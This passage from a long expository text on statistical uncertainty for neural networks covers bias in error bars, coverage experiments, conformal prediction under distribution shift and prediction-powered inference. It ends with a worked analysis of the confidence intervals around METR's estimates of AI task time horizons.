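A prediction interval for a new y can keep its coverage despite this mistake, because the noise estimate includes the misfit and so widens the interval. A confidence interval for f(x) loses coverage because it uses only the variance among the networks, which leaves out the misfit.

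Jiménez and colleagues had simulated the data, so they could also repeat the study. They drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 observations per data set, the variance of the predictions across all 200 networks averaged 0.041, but the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.007 and a bootstrap's was 0.006. With 500 observations, the variance averaged 0.013, and the two estimates were 0.004 and 0.003. The estimated uncertainty fell as the data grew, even in the wavy region where the predictions were still far off.

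Some Bayesian methods overestimated the variance instead. With 100 observations, the Laplace approximation gave a variance of 4.2, about 100 times the variance found by repeating the study, and a method that samples from the posterior gave 2.1. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on what the analyst could still learn, but as these two cases show, the estimates can also be much too high.

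They also recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data alone can't show the hospital how much of the error is bias, because the errors on those data include both noise and bias. A physician who knows that patients with the same injury usually recover within a day or two of each other could judge whether the reported noise is too large.

### Does a flexible class remove the bias?

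One reply is that a neural network's model class is never wrong. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, so some network can follow seven waves, which a straight line can't.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that this removes the approximation error. It doesn't remove the estimation bias, because a class that contains the true function also contains countless others that fit the data equally well, including some that fit all the noise. Training has to favour some of these functions over others. Analysts usually steer it towards smoother ones with regularisation, such as penalising large weights, stopping early or randomly switching off units.

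Regularisation improves predictions by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Suppose one patient should take 5 days longer than average to recover. Without regularisation, a network's estimates of this difference would scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 4 in repeated studies. Now suppose regularisation shrinks every estimate by 40%. The estimates then average 3 with a standard deviation of 2.4. The mean squared error falls from 16 to

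2² + 2.4² = 9.8,

so the regularised network predicts better. But an interval of 1.96 × 2.4 days on either side covers the true difference only 87% of the time, compared with 95% before.

The error bar also shrinks by 40%, so the regularised network looks more certain as it becomes biased. Collecting more data may not restore the coverage, which depends only on the ratio of the bias to the standard deviation. If the hospital retunes the networks for the best predictions each time it adds data, both can shrink at the same rate, leaving the ratio unchanged. To get valid intervals, the hospital would have to regularise less than is best for prediction or add an allowance for bias.

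### Calibrating the uncertainty

Until recently, researchers mostly judged these error bars by how useful they were for other tasks, such as spotting inputs unlike the training data. A well-known example is a 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. Jiménez and colleagues object that a method can do well on such tasks for reasons unrelated to measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a more direct check for yes-or-no outcomes. It groups together patients for whom the networks in an ensemble make the same set of predictions, for instance 5%, 10% and 15%. The ensemble is "epistemically calibrated" if, in every group, the share of patients who return to hospital equals the average prediction, which is 10% in this example. Hoarau shows that this holds exactly when, in every group, the average squared distance between the individual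 predictions and the share who return equals the variance of the predictions.

Hoarau says the result complements that of Jiménez and colleagues. Bias makes epistemic uncertainty impossible to estimate in general, but an analyst can test whether the reported uncertainty is trustworthy for groups of similar predictions.

The test is less demanding than it sounds, because its condition on the variance holds exactly when the mean of the predictions is right, however large or small the variance is. This follows because the average squared distance from a set of predictions to any number equals their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that number. If 10% of the patients return, predictions of 9% and 11% pass, and so do predictions of 0% and 20%.

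An ensemble can also pass the test while predicting the wrong probability for every patient. Suppose half the patients have a 5% chance of returning and half have a 15% chance, but all the networks predict 10% for everyone. One patient in ten returns, as predicted, and the variance of the predictions is zero, as the test requires. A confidence interval based on that variance would have no width and would miss the true probability for every patient.

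Hoarau's experiments still show how much the results depend on the model class. A Bayesian logistic regression, which assumes a straight boundary between the two outcomes, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data with a straight boundary. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, it was the second worst of the methods for which Hoarau considers the test appropriate.

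### Coverage experiments

The most direct check is to simulate data from a known function, compute the intervals and count how often they contain the truth. Meng and Li (2025), in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, did this for yes-or-no outcomes and for counts. The true function had ten inputs, of which only three mattered, and was nearly linear in the most important one. They simulated 300 data sets for each type of outcome and computed nominal 95% intervals for the true average outcome at 80 test points.

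Their own method trains 1,400 networks, each on a random part of the data (for example, about 220 of 400 observations), and averages the predictions. It estimates the standard error from how much the predictions depend on which observations each network was trained on. The table compares it with other methods.

| Method | Yes-or-no, 400 observations | Yes-or-no, 700 observations | Counts, 400 observations | Counts, 700 observations |
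|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Li's subsampling | 94.6% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Bootstrap | 95.4% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Bayesian network | 97.8% | 65.7% | 86.3% | 73.2% |

Deep ensembles and the bootstrap did well here, though their intervals were wider than those from subsampling. The Bayesian network's coverage fell sharply with more data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard deviation of its estimates fell from 0.27 to 0.11 as the sample grew from 400 to 700, while its average error rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55. Its intervals became less than half as wide, but its estimates were no more accurate. Meng and Li attribute these results to the difficulty of choosing the method's prior and settings.

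Meng and Li then repeated the experiment with narrower but deeper networks, and their own method's coverage fell to between 86% and 93%. In the case they examined most closely, the estimated standard error was 0.51 and the true one 0.49, so the intervals were about the right width. Coverage was still only 90% because the estimates were biased. They suggest that greater depth produces complicated interactions between inputs, which add bias if there isn't enough data.

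Meng and Li's theorem guarantees 95% coverage in large samples, but it assumes that the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. It also assumes that the true function is built from smooth functions of a few variables, that the outcomes follow the chosen type of distribution, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. They warn that the intervals may be unreliable after too little training or too much regularisation.

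Much larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2025) uses data simulated from five curved functions with two to ten inputs, with 20,000 to 100,000 observations. (ReLU, an operation used in many networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The researchers generated 100 data sets for each case and checked nominal 95% intervals at 100 new points per data set.

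Intervals from one version of the bootstrap contained the true value between 13% and 39% of the time. This version fits a network, adds simulated noise to its predictions to make artificial data sets, and fits a new network to each. The new networks scatter around the first network's predictions, so the intervals don't account for the first network's errors.

The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the real observations, covered the true function between 53% and 96% of the time. In one case with 20,000 observations, its intervals had an average width of 32% of the function's whole range and covered it 69% of the time. The method that Madrid Padilla and colleagues propose had 95% coverage with intervals only 27% of that range, so the ordinary bootstrap's intervals must often have been in the wrong place rather than too narrow.

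The method proposed by Madrid Padilla and colleagues had coverage between 95% and 96% in every case. It averages 1,000 refitted networks and widens the interval according to how far the networks' error on held-out data exceeds the estimated noise. This requires separating noise from misfit, which Barber showed is impossible without assumptions. Madrid Padilla and colleagues assume that the true average and the true noise level are both made up of simple, smooth functions, and they estimate the noise with a second network. They also add small allowances for the error in that estimate, using constants they acknowledge are arbitrary.

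Both groups also applied their methods to real data, where nobody can measure coverage because the true averages are unknown. Meng and Li estimated the chance of readmission for 2,632 intensive-care patients. Neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) predicted readmission equally well, but the networks' intervals averaged 12 percentage points wide and the forests' averaged 22. Nobody can tell from the data which intervals are closer to 95% coverage.

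For house values in California, Madrid Padilla and colleagues could report only the widths of the intervals. The bootstrap that gave the narrowest intervals in nearly all their simulations gave the widest here, four times as wide at the 95% level as those of the method they proposed.

### What the guarantees assume

Theorems about these intervals usually include an explicit assumption that the model class contains the truth. Jain and Bates prove that, in large samples, the bootstrap gives the same epistemic uncertainty as an exact Bayesian calculation, provided that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true distribution of the data. They concede that this assumption can "appear tenuous" for deep networks.

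When the model is wrong, the posterior and bootstrap standard deviations can differ. For the helpline's bunched calls, the Poisson model's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.4, while bootstrapping the 100 days gives about 0.8. Recording more days doesn't bring the ratio between them closer to one.

Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, build the distinction into their terminology. They work on particle physics, where collisions produce sprays of particles called jets. Some jets come from quarks and others from gluons, and physicists may want to estimate the share of a sample that came from quarks. This requires the density ratio r(x), which is how many times more probable a jet with measurements x is if it came from a quark than from a gluon. A network can learn this ratio from simulated jets, but any error in the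 learned ratio affects the estimated share.

Benevedes and Thaler state that their confidence intervals "address uncertainties but not mismodeling". They use "uncertainty" to mean what remains unknown after the analysis if the model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Mismodelling is a mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data. More data don't reduce it, and the analyst generally can't measure it.

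A network that counts its own misfit as noise overestimates the noise. A footnote illustrates this with a scientist whose dishonest rival gives her the wrong mean for a normal distribution. When she measures the variance around that mean, her estimate will be too high by the square of the error in the mean.

Their method tries to turn some of the mismodelling into uncertainty. The analyst trains several networks f₁, f₂ and so on, freezes them, and models the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum:

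log r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

She estimates the weights from a separate data set. A network may have thousands of parameters or more, but this model has only one weight for each network plus a constant, so the usual large-sample theory applies. The sandwich formula gives the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, which she can use to calculate standard errors for log r(x) and the share of quark jets.

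A deep ensemble gives every network the same weight, so it can't correct an error that all the networks share, but fitted weights sometimes can. Suppose one network's estimate of log r(x) is too low by e(x) and another's is too low by 2e(x). Their average is too low by 1.5e(x), but with weights of 2 and −1 the errors cancel. In Benevedes and Thaler's experiments, the weights added up to about 1 and some were negative.

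Benevedes and Thaler first tested the intervals on two normal distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1, for which the true ratio is known. They trained each kind of ensemble ten times and ran 300 trials for each training. Intervals from ensembles of two networks covered the true ratio too rarely. Coverage improved as the ensemble grew and was close to nominal with 16 networks. They attribute the undercoverage of the small ensembles to misspecification, because a weighted sum of fewer networks can represent fewer functions.

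For simulated quark and gluon jets, intervals for the quark share reached nominal coverage only with 32 networks. Coverage was also better when each network was trained on a resample of all the data than when each had its own small part, probably because the small parts produced poor networks. An ensemble of 32 equally weighted networks was noticeably biased, and its intervals, which did not account for error in the ratio, covered the true share too rarely.

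Adding networks doesn't always help. With too many weights for the amount of data, the large-sample formulas fail and coverage can drop again. The right number of networks differed between the two problems, and Benevedes and Thaler could find it because they knew the true answers. They admit that a weighted sum of networks is extremely unlikely to contain the exact ratio in practice, but argue that it is enough for the remaining mismodelling to be small compared with the reported uncertainty. The interval can't be used to check this, because the sandwich formula corrects its width and not its location.

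Physicists have an older alternative, the Neyman construction, which follows from the 1937 theory. It takes more computation but doesn't need an accurate network. For each possible quark share, the physicist simulates many experiments and records the network's estimate for each one. The interval contains every share for which the estimate from the real data would not be unusual. A bad network makes the interval wider, but the coverage stays correct as long as the simulator is accurate. The number of simulations grows quickly with the number of unknown quantities, which is why Benevedes and Thaler looked for a method that needs less computation.

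## Coverage without a correct model: conformal prediction

The hospital can measure how far its network's predictions are from the recovery times of patients who weren't in the training data, though it can't measure how far they are from the true average recovery times. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, uses the errors on those patients to build a prediction interval that keeps its stated coverage even if the model class doesn't contain the true function.

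### Ranking the errors

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital sets aside 99 patients whose recovery times it knows.

1. Train any model on the other patients.
2. For each of the 99, compute the error, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual recovery time.
3. Sort the 99 errors and call the 95th smallest q.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction ± q.

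This interval covers the new patient's recovery time at least 95% of the time if the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. When her error, which nobody knows yet, is ranked with the other 99, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The interval misses only if her error is larger than q. In that case her error is larger than at least 95 of the others, so it is in one of the top five places, which has probability 5/100. Ties can only make a miss less likely.

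For n held-out patients, the hospital takes the error whose rank is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. If n is 18 or less, that rank is higher than n, and the interval must be infinitely wide. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so a bad network makes the interval wider but still valid. Suppose average recovery time varies between records, with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 3 days. Suppose also that recovery times among patients with the same record have a standard deviation of 2 days, and that both distributions are normal. With plenty of held-out patients, a network that predicts each record's average exactly gives a margin of 3.9 days. One that predicts 10 days for everyone gives 7.1 days, and one that always predicts zero gives 15.9 days. All three intervals have 95% coverage. The hospital doesn't have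 to separate noise from misfit, because the next patient's error will include both.

The 95% is an average over repeated draws of the 99 held-out patients as well as over new patients. A hospital would probably compute its margin once and use it for years, and the coverage of that margin depends on which 99 patients the hospital drew. In about one draw in 40, the coverage is below 90%. With 9,999 held-out patients, the coverage is nearly always within half a percentage point of 95%.

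Setting patients aside leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by using every patient both to train the model and to measure its errors. For each possible recovery time, the hospital adds the new patient to the data as if she had recovered in that time, retrains the model, and keeps that time if her error is not among the largest 5%. The training method must treat all patients alike. Retraining a large network for every possible time is usually impractical.

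### An average over patients

The guarantee applies to the next outcome. It does not apply to a parameter, such as the effect of a drug, or to the average recovery time of patients with a given record. Medarametla and Candès showed that an assumption-free interval for those patients' median recovery time would be no easier to build than a prediction interval.

Coverage is also marginal, which means it holds on average over all patients. Suppose 90% of patients have simple injuries and 10% have complex ones. The predictions are accurate on average for both groups, but recovery times scatter around them by 1 day for simple injuries and 5 days for complex ones. Split conformal prediction gives everyone the same margin, about 3.4 days. That covers almost 100% of the simple cases but only 50% of the complex ones, which averages 95%.

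That patient needs conditional coverage, meaning coverage of at least 95% among patients with each particular record. Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates their result. If no single record has positive probability, any method with this guarantee would give intervals of infinite average length at almost every record.

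The proof works like the one about the gambler's rare loss. The second population matches the first, except that patients whose records are extremely close to a chosen record all take 1,000 days to recover. Samples almost never include these patients, so the interval for the chosen record must contain 1,000 days about 95% of the time in the first population too. The same argument applies to any other number of days.

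A more modest goal is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The hospital can reach it by building 99.5% intervals. If these missed more than 5% of such a group, those misses alone would exceed 0.5% of all patients, which 99.5% coverage rules out. In the example, everyone gets a margin of 9.8 days, five times the margin needed for the simple cases. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude solution. For normal noise with the same spread everywhere, the resulting intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, or 78% wider if the groups can be as small as 1% of patients.

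### Groups chosen in advance

The proof of that limit assumes we need coverage for every possible group, including collections of patients with nothing in common. The hospital can do much better if it names the groups it cares about. If the groups don't overlap, it can calibrate each one separately. With enough held-out patients of both kinds, the margins would be about 2 days for simple injuries and 9.8 for complex ones, and coverage would be 95% for each.

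Groups can overlap, since a patient can be under 25, diabetic and a smoker. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, make the margin a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. They choose the adjustments by quantile regression, which looks for a margin that 95% of the errors fall below. The fit also includes the new patient, and is repeated for each possible value of her error, so that she influences it as much as any held-out patient does. The exchangeability argument then applies within each group.

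The coverage in a group is at least 95%. If the errors have no ties, it is also at most

95% + k/((n + 1) × p),

where k is the number of groups, n the number of held-out patients and p the group's share of all patients. With ten groups, 4,999 held-out patients and a group that makes up a fifth of the population, coverage is between 95% and 96%. Leaving the new patient out of the fit is simpler, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues the coverage of that shortcut fell noticeably short once the number of groups reached 5% to 10% of the number of held-out cases.

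Adding groups eventually makes the interval infinitely wide, because a regression with more adjustments than held-out patients can fit the errors exactly. For richer collections of groups, Gibbs and colleagues penalise complicated fits. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method estimates how far each group's coverage is from the target.

They tried this on the violent crime rates of American communities, with a 90% target and 650 communities for calibration. They required exact coverage when communities are weighted by the share of residents in each of four racial groups, and accepted approximate coverage across age, income and unemployment. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% overall but not under the racial weightings, while their method reached 90% in every case. They also estimated that the intervals covered too few of the communities with older residents and too many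 of those with high incomes. These estimates closely matched coverage on separate test data at the two points where they compared them.

The analyst has to justify her choice of groups, much as she would a model class. But if she leaves a group out, she loses only the guarantee for that group, and the overall 95% coverage still holds.

### When the next case comes from a different population

The coverage guarantee now depends on exchangeability, as it depended on the model class in earlier sections, and exchangeability fails when the population changes. Suppose the hospital opens a trauma centre, and complex injuries rise from 10% to 30% of cases. With the single margin of 3.4 days, coverage falls to 85%, although neither kind of injury has changed. The separate margins would keep coverage at 95%, so coverage within groups also protects against changes in the mix of groups.

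If only the mix of records changes, the hospital can also reweight its held-out errors. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting each error by how much more common that kind of record has become restores coverage. The hospital needs to know the new proportions or estimate them well. Reweighting doesn't help if recovery times change for patients with the same record. If a new infection doubled the scatter around the predictions, a 95% margin would cover 67% of patients.

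*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit on the loss of coverage that applies to any data. The limit uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For independent cases, coverage falls by at most twice the average distance between a held-out case's distribution and the new case's. If the average distance is 0.02, a 95% interval still covers at least 91% of the time. Only the distribution of the errors matters, so a change that doesn't affect the errors doesn't reduce coverage.

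They also give recent cases more weight. If each case gets 1% less weight than the one after it, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from one case to the next, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. If the population changed abruptly 300 cases ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most 5 points. The weighting makes the margin noisier, because the weighted data are equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases. The limit on drift is an assumption that the data can't confirm, like the limit on the bakery's scale.

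Barber and colleagues tested the weights on two data sets with a 90% target. The first records electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the outcomes, and weighted ones covered about 89%. When the researchers shuffled the data into random order, making them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, so the time order caused the loss. The second records the change in the Democratic vote in each American county between 2016 and 2020. Intervals calibrated on counties in the Eastern time zone covered only 74.3% of the other counties. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics raised coverage only to between 82% and 84%.

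The amount of coverage that prediction sets will lose under a distribution shift is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, and Lee calibrated their 90% prediction sets on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on cases from after July 2020. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for a change in the data detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with how much coverage fell.

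A better predictor of coverage loss was how much the model relied on its most important input, with a correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks, and one task with high reliance on a single input lost almost no coverage. As with specification tests, a test can show that an assumption is false without showing whether the failure matters for the interval.

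Unlike a confidence interval for a parameter, a prediction interval can be checked against the outcome. A hospital that learns each patient's recovery time can count its misses and widen the margin when there are too many. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule that adjusts the margin after every case and keeps the long-run share of misses near the target for any sequence of outcomes. Meeting the target can require wider intervals. In Lee's experiments, the rule restored coverage under severe shifts but made the prediction sets much less informative.

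If outcomes for the new population aren't available, the analyst can use the model's predictions in their place. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower bounds on coverage for this approach that depend on the classifier's loss and the size of the shift. In its experiments on images, a version of the approach reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020) found that the coverage of neural-network error bars without a conformal step also falls as test images become more distorted.

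### Prediction sets for language models

For a multiple-choice question, the conformal method reports a set of answers. The analyst records the probability the model gives to the correct answer on each calibration question and finds the threshold that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new question, the analyst reports every answer whose probability is at or above that threshold.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained model fixed and changed only two run-time settings, quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory) and temperature (which makes the probabilities more or less extreme). They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, at a temperature of 0.5. When calibration used the same settings as the test,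 prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When calibration used one of 11 other combinations of settings, average coverage was 63.9%, and for the worst combination it was 50.8%.

Lowering a model's temperature can make a prediction set miss the correct answer. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 2, it gives them about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 30% would include both answers at the higher temperature but only the first at the lower one, so the set would miss the second answer if it were correct.

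The loss was much smaller on some other tests, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. Calibration varied both settings at once, so the experiments don't cleanly separate their effects. Doula and Mühlhäuser's most direct remedy is to calibrate under every combination that might be in use and choose the most cautious threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger, and it protects only against the combinations the analyst included.

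Changes in the questions can also matter. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems with an 88% target and tested it on increasingly different material, up to graduate-level science questions. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum, but this is weak reassurance because that minimum is roughly the target minus the total variation distance, so a distance of 0.4 would lower it to 48%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) changed the mix of subject areas in a test of detecting false statements by language models. The standard method stayed roughly on target on average, but its results varied more than those of a method that adapts to the mix.

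### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A learned model can also help build a confidence interval for a parameter, even if the model is wrong. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced one such method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose the hospital wants the average recovery time of the 100,000 patients it treated last year, but knows the recovery times of only 400, whom it chose at random and followed up. Recovery times have a standard deviation of 3.6 days, so the 400 alone give a margin of ±0.35 days. The network can predict a time for all 100,000, but the average prediction may be biased by an unknown amount. Prediction-powered inference uses the 400 to estimate that bias:

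estimate = average prediction for all 100,000 + average of (actual − predicted) for the 400.

If every prediction is 3 days too high, the first term is 3 days too high and the second is 3 days lower, so the error cancels. The uncertainty comes from the second term and depends on how much the network's errors vary. If their standard deviation is 2 days, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1 days and the margin is ±0.20 days. Without the network, the hospital would have needed to follow up 1,300 patients to get that margin.

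A useless network makes the interval wider, but the interval is still valid. If the network's predictions vary with a standard deviation of 3 days and have no relation to the outcomes, the margin grows to ±0.46 days, which is wider than it would be without the network. Later versions multiply the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, which is close to zero for a network like this. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for averages, which they call the difference estimator, and the 2023 paper extends it to medians and regression coefficients. The method doesn't conflict with the impossibility results for individual records, because the hospital only needs to know the network's average error.

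The method mainly requires that the 400 patients be a random sample and that none of their data were used to train the network. Suppose slow recoverers are less likely to answer the follow-up call, so that the average of (actual − predicted) is 0.2 days lower among those who answer than among all patients. The bias is then two standard errors, and coverage falls to 48%. Pollsters face the same problem. The hospital can reduce this bias by choosing patients at random and pursuing those who don't answer, but it can't make its model class contain the truth.

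### Simulating every possible answer

The Neyman construction, which physicists can use to estimate the share of quark jets in a sample, also keeps its coverage when the network is bad. Benevedes and Thaler call it the state of the art in collider physics.

Suppose a network labels 5,000 of 10,000 jets as quarks and the rest as gluons. A physicist simulates many such samples for each possible quark share, and the interval consists of every share for which 5,000 lies within the middle 95% of the simulated counts. At the true share, the real count falls in that range 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the interval contains the true share. This holds however the network classifies the jets, because it classifies the simulated ones the same way.

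If the network labels 80% of quark jets and 20% of gluon jets as quarks, the interval runs from about 48.4% to 51.6%. If the network is barely better than guessing, with rates of 55% and 45%, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The physicist doesn't need to know these rates, because the simulated counts already reflect them.

The simulator has to be accurate, though. Suppose the better network labels 22% of real gluon jets as quarks but only 20% of simulated ones. If the true quark share is 50%, the network labels an average of 5,100 real jets as quarks. The interval is then centred on about 51.7% on average, two standard errors too high, and its coverage is 48%.

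The simulator is a model class in Neyman's original sense, since the guarantee covers only the distributions it can generate. A physicist who doubts the 20% can treat the gluon rate as a second unknown and simulate every combination of values for the two unknowns. This expands the model, as before, which widens the interval and also requires more computing. With 50 values for each unknown, one unknown requires 50 sets of simulations and four require more than six million.

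## A worked case: the error bars on AI time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It publishes each estimate with a 95% interval, which allows for the chance that a different set of tasks would have given a different answer. METR calculates the interval as if the curve it fits has the right shape and the human time it assigns to each task is correct. During 2026, METR staff and several outsiders worked out how much those two assumptions matter.

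### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The system's own working time is usually several times shorter. The January 2026 version of the test (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*) has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest up to 30 hours.

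METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the remaining 29%, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task. Maximum likelihood picks h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

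For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6. On the curve, its chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 91% on a 15-minute task and 80% on a task of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is its 80% time horizon.

### Which tasks METR happened to write

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting values of h.

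Redrawing whole tasks matters because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they do 83% of the time. A standard error that treated every attempt as separate evidence would be too small, as it was for the helpline's bunched calls. The bootstrap avoids this problem.

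Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and in some redrawn samples Opus 4.6 passes so many of them that the fitted curve falls to 50% only beyond the longest task. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

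The bootstrap treats the tasks as a random sample from some larger population, but nobody has a list of that population. METR's staff mostly write tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changes the quantity it is estimating.

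Of the seven systems for which METR listed both estimates, six had a new estimate inside the old interval. This supports the old intervals less than it seems to, because they describe how estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite kept most of the old ones. Enlarging the suite narrowed the intervals; for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

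### The shape of the curve

In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the statistician Alexander Barry examined the choices that the bootstrap leaves fixed. One was a penalty for steep slopes in METR's software, a mistake that METR had just corrected. The penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For a very capable system, most of the tasks are shorter than the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve fitted to them reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

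A shallow slope can also come from failures on easy tasks. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. Suppose a system fails one of ten attempts at trivial tasks. That result is about 17 times more probable under a curve that predicts 98% success than under one that predicts 99.9%. Maximum likelihood therefore flattens the curve to accommodate a few such failures, which also moves the 50% point, even though that point is at tasks that take people hours.

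Barry demonstrated the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at every task under 15 minutes. This improved its performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 50% horizons of other systems hardly changed, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

He then fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some had thicker tails, which gave failures on easy tasks a higher probability. One capped success at 99.5%, one gave all systems the same slope, and several assumed only that the curve was smooth or declined steadily. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

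To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, though most of the others did about as well. We can calculate from his figures that the shared-slope curve puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below METR's 12 hours. Like the heart-disease models that passed the same specification test, several curves are consistent with the data but give different answers.

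Barry concludes overall that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside METR's intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. This is an important point in METR's favour. An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is already too wide for readers to rely on the figure of 12 hours, so changing it to 8 makes little difference to anyone who took the interval seriously. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

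Even if the alternative estimates stay inside the interval, its coverage can be below 95%. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 12 hours down to 5.3 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.42. If the right answer were on average 35% lower than METR's curve gives, the bias would be 0.43, about one standard error, and coverage would be roughly 83%. An analyst who wanted to allow for that much bias could use the wider multiplier from the expanded models, 2.65 instead of 1.96, which would move the lower end from 5.3 hours to about 4. These figures are rough because the real interval is lopsided. Most of Barry's alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, so the errors also seem to be mostly in one direction.

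An error in the curve's shape matters more where the interval is narrower. METR's formula uses a straight line, with difficulty rising steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced that line with a flexible rising curve. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each system. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve to all 26 systems together, so they had much more data to estimate its shape. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a three-minute task in this suite is about as hard for an AI system as a half-hour one. Outside that range it is close to a straight line.

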